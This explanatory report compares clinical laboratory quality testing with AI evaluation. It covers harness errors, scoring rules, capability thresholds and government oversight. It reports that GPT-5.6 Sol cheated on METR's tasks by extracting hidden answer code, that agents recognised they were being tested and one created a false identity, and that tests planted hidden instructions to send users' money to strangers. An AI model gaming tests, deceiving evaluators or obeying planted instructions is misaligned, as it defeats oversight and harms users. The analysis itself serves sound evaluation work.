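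### Why so few results exist

A study of 14 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, cited by WHO, found that only 1.3 percent of clinical laboratories were assigned to test for bacteria, and 18 percent of those had access to automated susceptibility testing. Patients often pay for their own tests, and a culture takes days, so a doctor with only one or two antibiotics available has little reason to order a culture.

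Countries' own answers suggest that such shortages are common. In 2026, 183 countries, or 94 percent of WHO's members, completed a survey on antimicrobial resistance. KBC reported that only 36 percent of them said they had a national reference laboratory equipped to test the selected bacteria and fungi. A 2024 UN declaration set a target for 80 percent of countries to have comprehensive testing capacity by 2030. Among the surveyed countries, that would mean an increase from about 66 to 146 in four years.

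The 36 percent figure may be too low or too high. The survey question covers fungi as well as bacteria, so a country with a good bacteriology laboratory could still fail to qualify. But Tribune Online's *WHO warns of gaps in global fight against drug-resistant infections* (2026) notes that the survey is a self-assessment, and officials may overrate their laboratories. The number of countries with a national plan against resistance rose from 79 in 2017 to 173, yet only 22 percent reported both enough funding and full implementation.

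Besides a lack of money, AMR Insights attributes gaps in the South Centre countries to weak digital systems, staff shortages and disruption from the COVID-19 pandemic. In wealthier regions the difficulty is often organisation. Sixteen of the 51 countries that WHO analysed in its European region lack a standardised national approach and national coordination, according to dpa-AFX's *Common Bacteria Becoming Highly Resistant To 'last-resort' Antibiotics*.

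Foreign aid has paid for much of the recent progress, and two major donors have pulled back. Britain's £265 million Fleming Fund provided equipment, training and surveillance support in more than 20 countries in Africa and Asia. In July 2025 the British government confirmed that it would end the funding as it cut its aid budget.

Some evidence suggests that the Fund's support worked. In the survey of national progress, countries that received it reported more improvement in human surveillance than other countries eligible for aid, even after adjustment for income. The difference was small, 0.11 on a standardised scale, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The countries graded their own progress, and the Fund may have chosen those most willing to improve. A stronger test will be possible once the grants have stopped. If these countries' reports to GLASS then shrink more than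 those of their neighbours, the Fund was sustaining the laboratories as well as starting them.

The United States, long WHO's largest donor, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The direct effect on GLASS is harder to trace than that of losing the Fleming Fund, because the American contribution to WHO paid for many programmes. But the CDC helped fund the 2023 GLASS manual, along with the Fleming Fund, and set up GLASS's enhanced gonorrhoea surveillance jointly with WHO. A WHO collaborating centre at a Boston hospital also develops the WHONET software, which more than 2,300 laboratories use. WHO still listed the centre as WHONET's developer in July 2026, after the withdrawal.

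In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance for 2026 to 2036, replacing the 2015 plan that led to GLASS. Down To Earth reported that member states called for stronger surveillance and more money, and that the plan treats resistance in people, animals, plants and the environment as one problem. Member states had already committed to share data with GLASS and equip laboratories by 2030, less than halfway through the new plan. To meet these commitments, countries that lost foreign support in 2025 and 2026 will have to pay for staff, reagents and repairs themselves.

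## The same AI model measured by different evaluators

Government institutes that test AI have run joint exercises that partly resemble an EQA. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name after talks in San Diego, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

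Unlike laboratories in an EQA, the institutes had no established right answer to compare their results with, so their exercises show how closely evaluators agree but not which of them is correct.

### Three institutes and one open model

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download this model's weights (the numbers that define a trained model), so each institute could test the same model, much as every EQA laboratory receives the same strain. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results for two well-known benchmarks, GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension, with some questions that the passage does not answer).

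| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | SQuAD 2.0 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

For GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore institutes even used the same eight examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to the harness's parser, which picks the final answer out of the model's text, and its limit on response length. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the parser looks for the answer in the wrong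 place or the limit cuts the response off before the answer.

This was laboratory error. The model was the same, but the harness measured it incorrectly, just as a shallow agar plate distorts an inhibition zone. Such faults nearly always lower the score, so averaging scores from more evaluators would not cancel them out.

After the repair, the British score was still 1.6 points below the American one. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so a model that answers 95 percent correctly has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,319), or 0.6 points, which matches the British margin. If the institutes all used the full set, the choice of questions cannot explain the gap. The two institutes that shared worked examples scored 0.2 points apart, so the examples are a likely cause.

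Scores on SQuAD 2.0 differ for another reason. An F1 score combines precision, the share of words in the model's answer that belong to the reference answer, with recall, the share of reference words that the model included. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "city of Paris", precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × (1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 + 1) = 0.5. Instructions that make a model answer briefly can therefore raise its score without improving its reading comprehension.

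The institutes made no mistakes, but they used different methods, and the best and worst scores were 9.4 points apart. The exercise can't show which difference mattered most, because the American prompt changed both the reasoning and the instructions while the Singaporean one added examples. The institutes concluded that evaluators should report a range of scores across prompting strategies.

Only the American institute ran a third benchmark, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the worked examples were in English even when the question was in another language, so part of the gap may come from the prompt.

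### Agents, tools and judges

A second exercise, in February 2025, tested language models in several languages. The third, later that year, tested agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to complete a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results.

In one half of the exercise, Singapore's institute gave two anonymous models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked outright for help with fraud or theft of private data. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was harmless but vague enough that a careless agent could leak information. The larger model, which had closed weights, behaved acceptably in 33 to 57 percent of tasks and the smaller open model in 14 to 35 percent, depending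 on the language.

Singapore ran all the main tests, so these figures do not compare laboratories. The exercise did compare how human annotators and two other AI models, acting as judges, classified the same transcripts as pass or fail. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the two judges disagreed with the humans about 23 and 28 percent of the time on average. In bacterial susceptibility testing, this would be called category agreement of about 77 and 72 percent.

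Some of the disagreement resembles a difference in breakpoints. When an agent began a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question, the humans failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the crime was incomplete. Other disagreements were reading errors, as when one judge noted that the agent had started a harmful task but still classified the outcome as an outright refusal.

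The exercise also produced a false sign of safety. When the user was harmless, both models did better in Farsi than in English, even where a hidden instruction was present. Canada's institute, which analysed the Farsi results, suspected that the models followed Farsi instructions less well and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. Similarly, an isolate can look susceptible to a drug when poor broth is what keeps it from growing.

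The larger model's pass rate in English is 57.1 percent in Canada's chapter and 60 percent in France's. The difference might come from how each chapter treated responses that annotators could not judge, since removing them from the denominator raises the percentage.

The other half of the exercise was closer to an EQA. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from InterCode, two sets of hacking puzzles. They agreed on common settings and then varied them one at a time. The main text does not give each institute's baseline scores, so readers can't check how closely the three sets of results matched.

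| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of the output) from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average InterCode score fell by 39%; Model F's success rate changed little |
| Limit on text per attempt from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments) | Almost no additional successes |
| Different instructions to the agent | No significant effect |
| Removal of one tool | No significant effect on success, but far more tokens used |
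| Ten attempts per task instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

The models worked around the missing tools, for example by running Python from the command line. This suggests evaluators need not match every detail of a harness, although two fairly weak models are limited evidence for such a rule.

The rule for counting repeated attempts matters more. On 57 percent of the InterCode tasks, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its average score on that task is 30 percent, but its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. An evaluator who counts a task as solved after one success and another who averages the attempts could publish very different figures from identical tests.

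Some of the tasks were faulty. A keyword search found signs of a problem with the test environment in 40 percent of Model F's failures and 13 percent of Model E's. In one task, the prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the actual file was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. DTU retests its swabs before shipping them to catch faults of this kind. The results also contain a labelling error. The analysis shows that Model E lost accuracy as temperature rose, but the key findings and the British institute's later summary attribute the loss to Model F.

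### Guidance on automated tests

The network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), appeared in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic scoring.

The network requires the same scoring for every model, but allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to learn what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may limit another's performance. Evaluators should record the exact model version, the company that served it, the code and the settings, and keep complete logs.

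To prevent evaluators from tuning a harness to the questions they report, the network recommends separating the questions into three sets: two to five for exploration, typically 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. Holding questions back makes the final score less precise. If a benchmark has 200 questions and 50 remain for the final run, a model that answers 80 percent correctly has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or 5.7 points. The 95 percent interval is about 11 points either way, wider than the whole spread on SQuAD 2.0. The network presents the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark can have a much bigger final set.

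Another recommendation is to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This can reveal a badly configured model. Singapore's institute, for example, looked for a fault because its GSM8K score was low. But the comparison gives evaluators no reason to look for a bug that happens to produce the expected score.

The guidance does not cover how to interpret results and leaves most agent-specific questions to other documents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans to address agents next. Some of the widest gaps between published scores come from agent tests.

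### Three ways to count cheating

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Its suite has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

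| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows why the rule has so much influence. A model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent (3/10) if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent (3/5) if METR discards the cheating attempts, and 80 percent (8/10) if cheating counts as success. The horizon is below eight hours under the first rule and above it under the other two.

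All three estimates use the same runs, so the difference between them resembles a moved breakpoint, or the choice in Zürich and Cork of whether to group I with R. The rule used also affects rankings. Sol is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 under the standard rule and well ahead of it under either of the others. But the comparison with breakpoints is limited because METR must first detect the cheating, and undetected cases would raise the score under all three rules.

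Discarding the attempts creates a separate problem because the missing results are not a random sample, as also happened with fosfomycin in Bucharest. METR lost all its data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding flaws in a test, which is a skill, but not the one METR set out to measure.

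The two higher estimates also come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the longest tasks. When bacteria grow in every well up to 8 mg/L, a laboratory reports only that the MIC is above 8 mg/L. Similarly, METR did not consider any of its figures robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's highest capability threshold for AI self-improvement.

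### Two harnesses for one set of games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses and at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The scores below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

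| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, explains much of the effect. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every move, with a shrinking record of what it had tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized earlier play instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also support this explanation.

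The two harnesses use different methods, as the CLSI and EUCAST broth tests for amoxicillin-clavulanate do, and neither is faulty. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which suits comparisons between models. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for managing long conversations, so it better indicates what a customer can achieve. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

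No fixed multiplier converts one score into the other, just as none converts CLSI figures into EUCAST ones. Changing the settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, while Astra's best score on the games ARC Prize keeps largely private rose 1.6-fold. At low effort, Astra's score rose more than fivefold.

Many news outlets mixed the methods by comparing the 99.9 percent in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage did the same. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still an eightfold increase.

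### An index with new questions

Artificial Analysis combines the results of several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Astra scored 61 at launch, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to TNW. The next day Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a version that had harder tasks and more private questions, and it revised the index again soon afterwards. In its table for version 4.3, dated 7 September 2026, both models scored 53.

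Astra's score fell eight points and Fable's fell 13 because the new index uses different questions. Nobody has reported a change in either model. On a chart, the drops resemble the jump that follows a new breakpoint table, but a new breakpoint changes only the category of an existing measurement. The revision is closer to what would happen to WHO's "one in six" if WHO added several drugs to its 93 combinations. Stored answers to the old questions cannot be converted to the new scale, so the company has to run old models again. Subtracting a constant would not work either, because the revision also removed the gap between the two models' scores.

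### Which laboratory remedies carry over

An open model makes an excellent reference sample because its weights do not mutate in transit, as bacteria can, and an evaluator can keep an exact copy for decades. The conditions it runs under still vary. NAAIMES warns that companies may serve the same model with different capabilities, for instance because they have rounded its weights to save computing power or limited how much text it can process at once.

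Closed models are harder to share because developers decide who gets access and to what. OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, but ARC Prize could not see Astra's reasoning at all. Evaluators who nominally test the same closed model may have received different versions of it or different levels of access.

Transcripts might be better reference samples than models. A panel of experts could agree on which of a hundred transcripts contain cheating or a harmful act, and an organiser could then send the transcripts to many evaluators and ask them the same question. The evaluators would not need access to the models, and the comparison would measure how they judge transcripts, the step that decided METR's result. The network's third exercise did something similar with its human annotators and judges, but even people disagreed about some of the tasks.

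AI evaluators could also use control ranges. Before testing a new model, they could run an old open one and check that its score falls within a published range. With a GSM8K range of 94.8 to 96.4 percent, taken from the corrected results, Singapore's 89.9 percent would have stood out immediately. But a range is valid only for a fixed procedure, so the evaluators would first have to agree on a prompt. An old model also won't test the parts of a harness that matter for new ones. For example, deleting private reasoning wouldn't change the score of a model that produces none. The *E. coli* control strain has a similar weakness at high MICs.

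Cost may limit the use of control ranges in agent tests. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on the run in which Astra scored 62.7 percent. At that price, the 20 repeats a laboratory might run to establish a range would cost more than half a million dollars. A single run per setting leaves odd results unexplained, such as Astra scoring higher on the standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort.

The strongest case is for publishing raw results. Logs are useful in the same way as MICs, because anyone who has them can apply a new scoring rule to old runs. The institutes used logs to correct the GSM8K scores, and METR could calculate three horizons because it had a record of each attempt. Evaluators cannot learn from logs what a model would have done with another prompt or more memory, just as the Bucharest hospital could not recover MICs below the lowest concentration on its panel.

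OpenAI's launch figures for Astra show what happens without such records. Five results changed after publication, according to a *Fortune* comparison of saved copies of the announcement, cited by TNW. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented facts, went from 4.2 to 2 percent and back. An earlier draft for journalists gave 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which is Astra's score at maximum effort. Its score at high effort is 99.9 percent, so OpenAI probably switched to the better of two runs. The company told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. That variation is a reason to publish every run, because the best of six noisy scores tends to be higher than a typical one. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel proposed a milder rule, that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

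Publishing an AI test question can make it less useful, because the question can end up in the next model's training data. Microbiology doesn't have this problem, since publishing an MIC has no effect on the next isolate. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), argues that reports should be detailed enough for others to understand and trust the results. Canada's institute would still withhold sensitive material, such as questions about weapons or methods of defeating a model's safeguards.

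Hidden test sets address that leak. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private, and both ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis do so for part of their tests. Unlike an EQA, which hides the answers from the people doing the measuring, a hidden test set hides the questions from the model's developer. But an evaluator who tests a closed model through its developer's servers still has to send the questions there. Outsiders also cannot check hidden questions for errors like the misnamed file in InterCode.

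A further obstacle is the developer's control over what evaluators publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its text. METR did not change its conclusions because of this review, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. It also warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

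### Where models differ from bacteria

The international standard sets when the broth test ends, but elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, has no agreed stopping point. An evaluator can always try another prompt, add a tool or allow more attempts. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator stopped too early.

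Evaluators could at least report how the score changes with effort, as Seah and colleagues did for the hacking tests. They calculated the success rate at budgets from 10,000 to 5 million tokens and found little gain beyond 1 million, but warned that stronger models might keep improving past that point. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

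An AI model may also have read a benchmark's questions and answers online during training, so a higher score can reflect memory. Susceptibility testing does not have this problem, because *E. coli* does not learn the concentrations in the wells from earlier experiments. Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8 percent on the largely private ones with the same harness. Exposure could explain such a gap, but so could easier public games, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

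AI tests can also become saturated, meaning that their scores no longer separate strong models. The institutes already considered GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 probably saturated in 2024, and OpenAI claims that Astra has saturated ARC-AGI-3, as well as a mathematics benchmark and a hacking benchmark. When a bacterial isolate grows in every well, a technician can add another well with twice the antibiotic concentration, and the result stays on the same scale. Harder questions for AI take experts months to write, and 50 percent on the new test may not represent more ability than 95 percent on the old one.

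Laboratories can retest bacteria for as long as they keep them frozen, so the Brussels laboratory could retest isolates from 1985 by two methods. Outsiders can test a closed AI model only while its developer offers it, and cannot repeat a disputed test after the developer withdraws it. The developer can also change how the model runs without changing its name. Independent archives of closed models would solve this, but companies have strong commercial and security reasons to refuse. For now, open models are the only ones outsiders can be sure of retesting in ten years.

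The staff of an EQA laboratory know that they are handling test samples, but this does not change how the bacteria grow. An AI model may respond to signs that it is being tested. In the English tasks of the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases with one model and five with the other in which the agent appeared aware that it was in a simulation. One agent created a false identity, filled in an application for an American social security number and described the work as an exercise. METR also observed that Sol reasoned about the test environment.

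NAAIMES advises evaluators to report such remarks but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers have no established way to measure that. Tasks that closely resemble ordinary use would help, as disguised samples would in an EQA. The direction of the error is also unclear, since a model that recognises a test might behave better, or might do something harmful because it treats the situation as make-believe.

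METR found Sol's cheating partly reassuring because the model did little to hide it, which made it easy to detect. If a later model misbehaves much less, it may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR concluded that evaluators cannot tell which through pre-release testing unless they have deep access to the developer's internal systems.

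## Danger thresholds for AI systems set by companies and governments

The leading AI companies set their own capability thresholds and promise stricter safeguards for any model that exceeds one. Anthropic calls this an "if-then" commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies.

### What three companies wrote

The table paraphrases the biological, chemical and cyber thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using the model.

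| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: meaningful help to a novice with basic training | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training | Uplift level 1: enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| New kinds of weapon | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could run the whole process through connected equipment | CB-2: the model could replace the few specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | No separate level |
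| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | No threshold | Uplift level 1: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| More advanced cyberattacks | Critical: finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a general goal | No threshold | No separate level |
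| Baseline for comparison | Tools of 2021 (for High in biology and chemistry) | Best AI models of 2023 (for CB-2) | No generative AI |

Measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose that 2 percent of novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 4 percent with the best models of 2023 and 6 percent with a new model. The new model triples the success rate relative to the first baseline and raises it by half relative to the second. If a company set its threshold at a doubling, the new model would cross it under the first baseline but not under the second.

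The companies' thresholds also refer to different amounts of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. Google DeepMind has an additional "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

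Google DeepMind's wording is the hardest to test directly, because whether a model adds expected harm depends on what it can do, how many people would try to misuse it, and what defences they would meet. OpenAI mostly considers the last two later, when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

### From a score to a decision

A technician who reads an MIC of 16 mg/L against a breakpoint of R > 8 mg/L must classify the isolate as resistant, but AI companies leave themselves a good deal of discretion in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests and chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have crossed one. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the scores along with other evidence and can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership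 decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework gives no details of the capability tests.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous capability level so that it has time to react. If a model reaches an alert threshold but staff judge that it is still far from the dangerous level, the response may include moving the threshold. That is defensible, since an alert that comes too early is of little use. But outsiders who know only that no alert was triggered cannot tell whether the model stayed below the original threshold or the company moved it. Google DeepMind says "the appropriate governance function" decides whether to release a model, but does not name that body's members.

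Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies instead on written arguments about risk, which its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being just as risky, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment.

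Companies have also assigned levels without concluding that a model had reached them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections (filters, access controls and security measures) to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. That July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

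Precaution is reasonable when an overly strict classification would inconvenience some scientists and an overly lax one could contribute to an attack. But it means that a "High" model may be one the company found to be above the threshold or one it could not show to be below it. EUCAST's unreachable breakpoints of 0.001 mg/L also make a category reflect policy rather than measurement, but EUCAST publishes the list of drugs they apply to. Anyone who counts High models over time has to find the reason for each classification in the company's announcements.

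As models improve, it has become harder to rule out that they have crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its judgements about a separate threshold, for automated AI research, were more subjective than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Anthropic's more recent classifications for weapons are firmer. The web page *CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic considered CB-1 "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview, and in September 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 above CB-1 and below CB-2.

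### The first Critical designation

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. It based this on several days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. On 1 September, after more tests, it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, the first of its models at that level.

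The 2025 framework required OpenAI, in this situation, to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, extended automated monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by the middle of the month OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and that the new monitoring had added about 20 percent to computing costs. The September announcement set out the safeguards that Critical capability requires.

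Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold. A strict reader would say development should have stopped on 7 August. OpenAI could answer that it stopped the unsafe part and had specified the safeguards by the time it confirmed the level. Either way, OpenAI wrote the rules for what happens at the threshold when it already had a model at or near that level and delay was expensive. By contrast, a standards committee that changes a breakpoint has no stake in whether a particular isolate is resistant.

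OpenAI has since relied more on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Such reviews can cover more than a threshold can, but outsiders will find it harder to compare two companies' arguments than their levels.

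### What governments require

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company policies were a foundation for the EU AI Act and for frontier AI laws in California and New York. These laws mostly require companies to set thresholds but let them choose the values. If health authorities worked this way, each hospital would have to publish its own breakpoints and follow them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Developers who sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and cover biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's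 own table has no cyber threshold, so the company must address cyber risk under the Code in another document.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would be well above that threshold but below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. To handle the difference in definitions, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense in its own policy and addresses the legal definition in separate documents.

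Laws also have to determine which models they cover, and legislators have used the amount of computation in training, which is easier to measure than capability. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore above the European threshold and below the Californian one, much as an isolate can be resistant under EUCAST and susceptible under CLSI. Two people with the same training records will calculate roughly the same figure, but it is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to train stronger models with the same amount of computation.

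The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release. It is not a regulator, so a worrying result has no automatic legal consequence. The United States has chosen voluntary tests of models' hacking ability. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed the testing framework by its August deadline, following an executive order of 2 June.

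### Two verdicts on one model

Before those tests were ready, the White House overruled a company's judgement about release. In late June, out of concern about cyberattacks, it told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, as Hashim reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. The government would approve customers one by one during a preview period, and OpenAI hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Under OpenAI's framework, the model's strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated High in cybersecurity, not Critical, and a High rating permits release once suitable safeguards are in place.

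This resembles one isolate with two categories, except that the government published no category. Hashim welcomed the government's action but criticised it for acting without defined standards or benchmarks for what makes a model safe to release. Officials may have agreed that the model was High but doubted the safeguards, considered it more capable than OpenAI did, or wanted time to finish their tests. Axios gave the last of these as part of the motive. A hospital that disputes a laboratory's R can look up the MIC and the breakpoint, but nobody outside the discussions could do the equivalent for GPT-5.6.

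The same concerns had blocked the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Fable earlier that month. Anthropic had no verdict of its own to compare, because its policy has no cyber threshold. The missing threshold also prevents a comparison between OpenAI's Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which scored equally on the September version of Artificial Analysis's general index. Astra is rated Critical in cybersecurity, while Claude Fable 5.1 has no formal level under Anthropic's policy. Equal general scores do not show that the two models are equally good at hacking, but a reader who sees a warning on only one could easily conclude that the other is safer.

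### Evidence from people, not benchmarks

Committees that set breakpoints can sometimes use data from clinical trials such as MERINO, which recorded whether patients survived. Comparable data on biological attacks would have to come from real attacks, so researchers can instead test whether access to an AI model helps untrained people do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet alone between June and August 2025. The participants attempted a series of tasks that together model the laboratory steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people in the group with models (5.2 percent) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 in the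 internet group (6.6 percent).

The trial had too few successes to reliably detect even a large effect. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 in favour of the models, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

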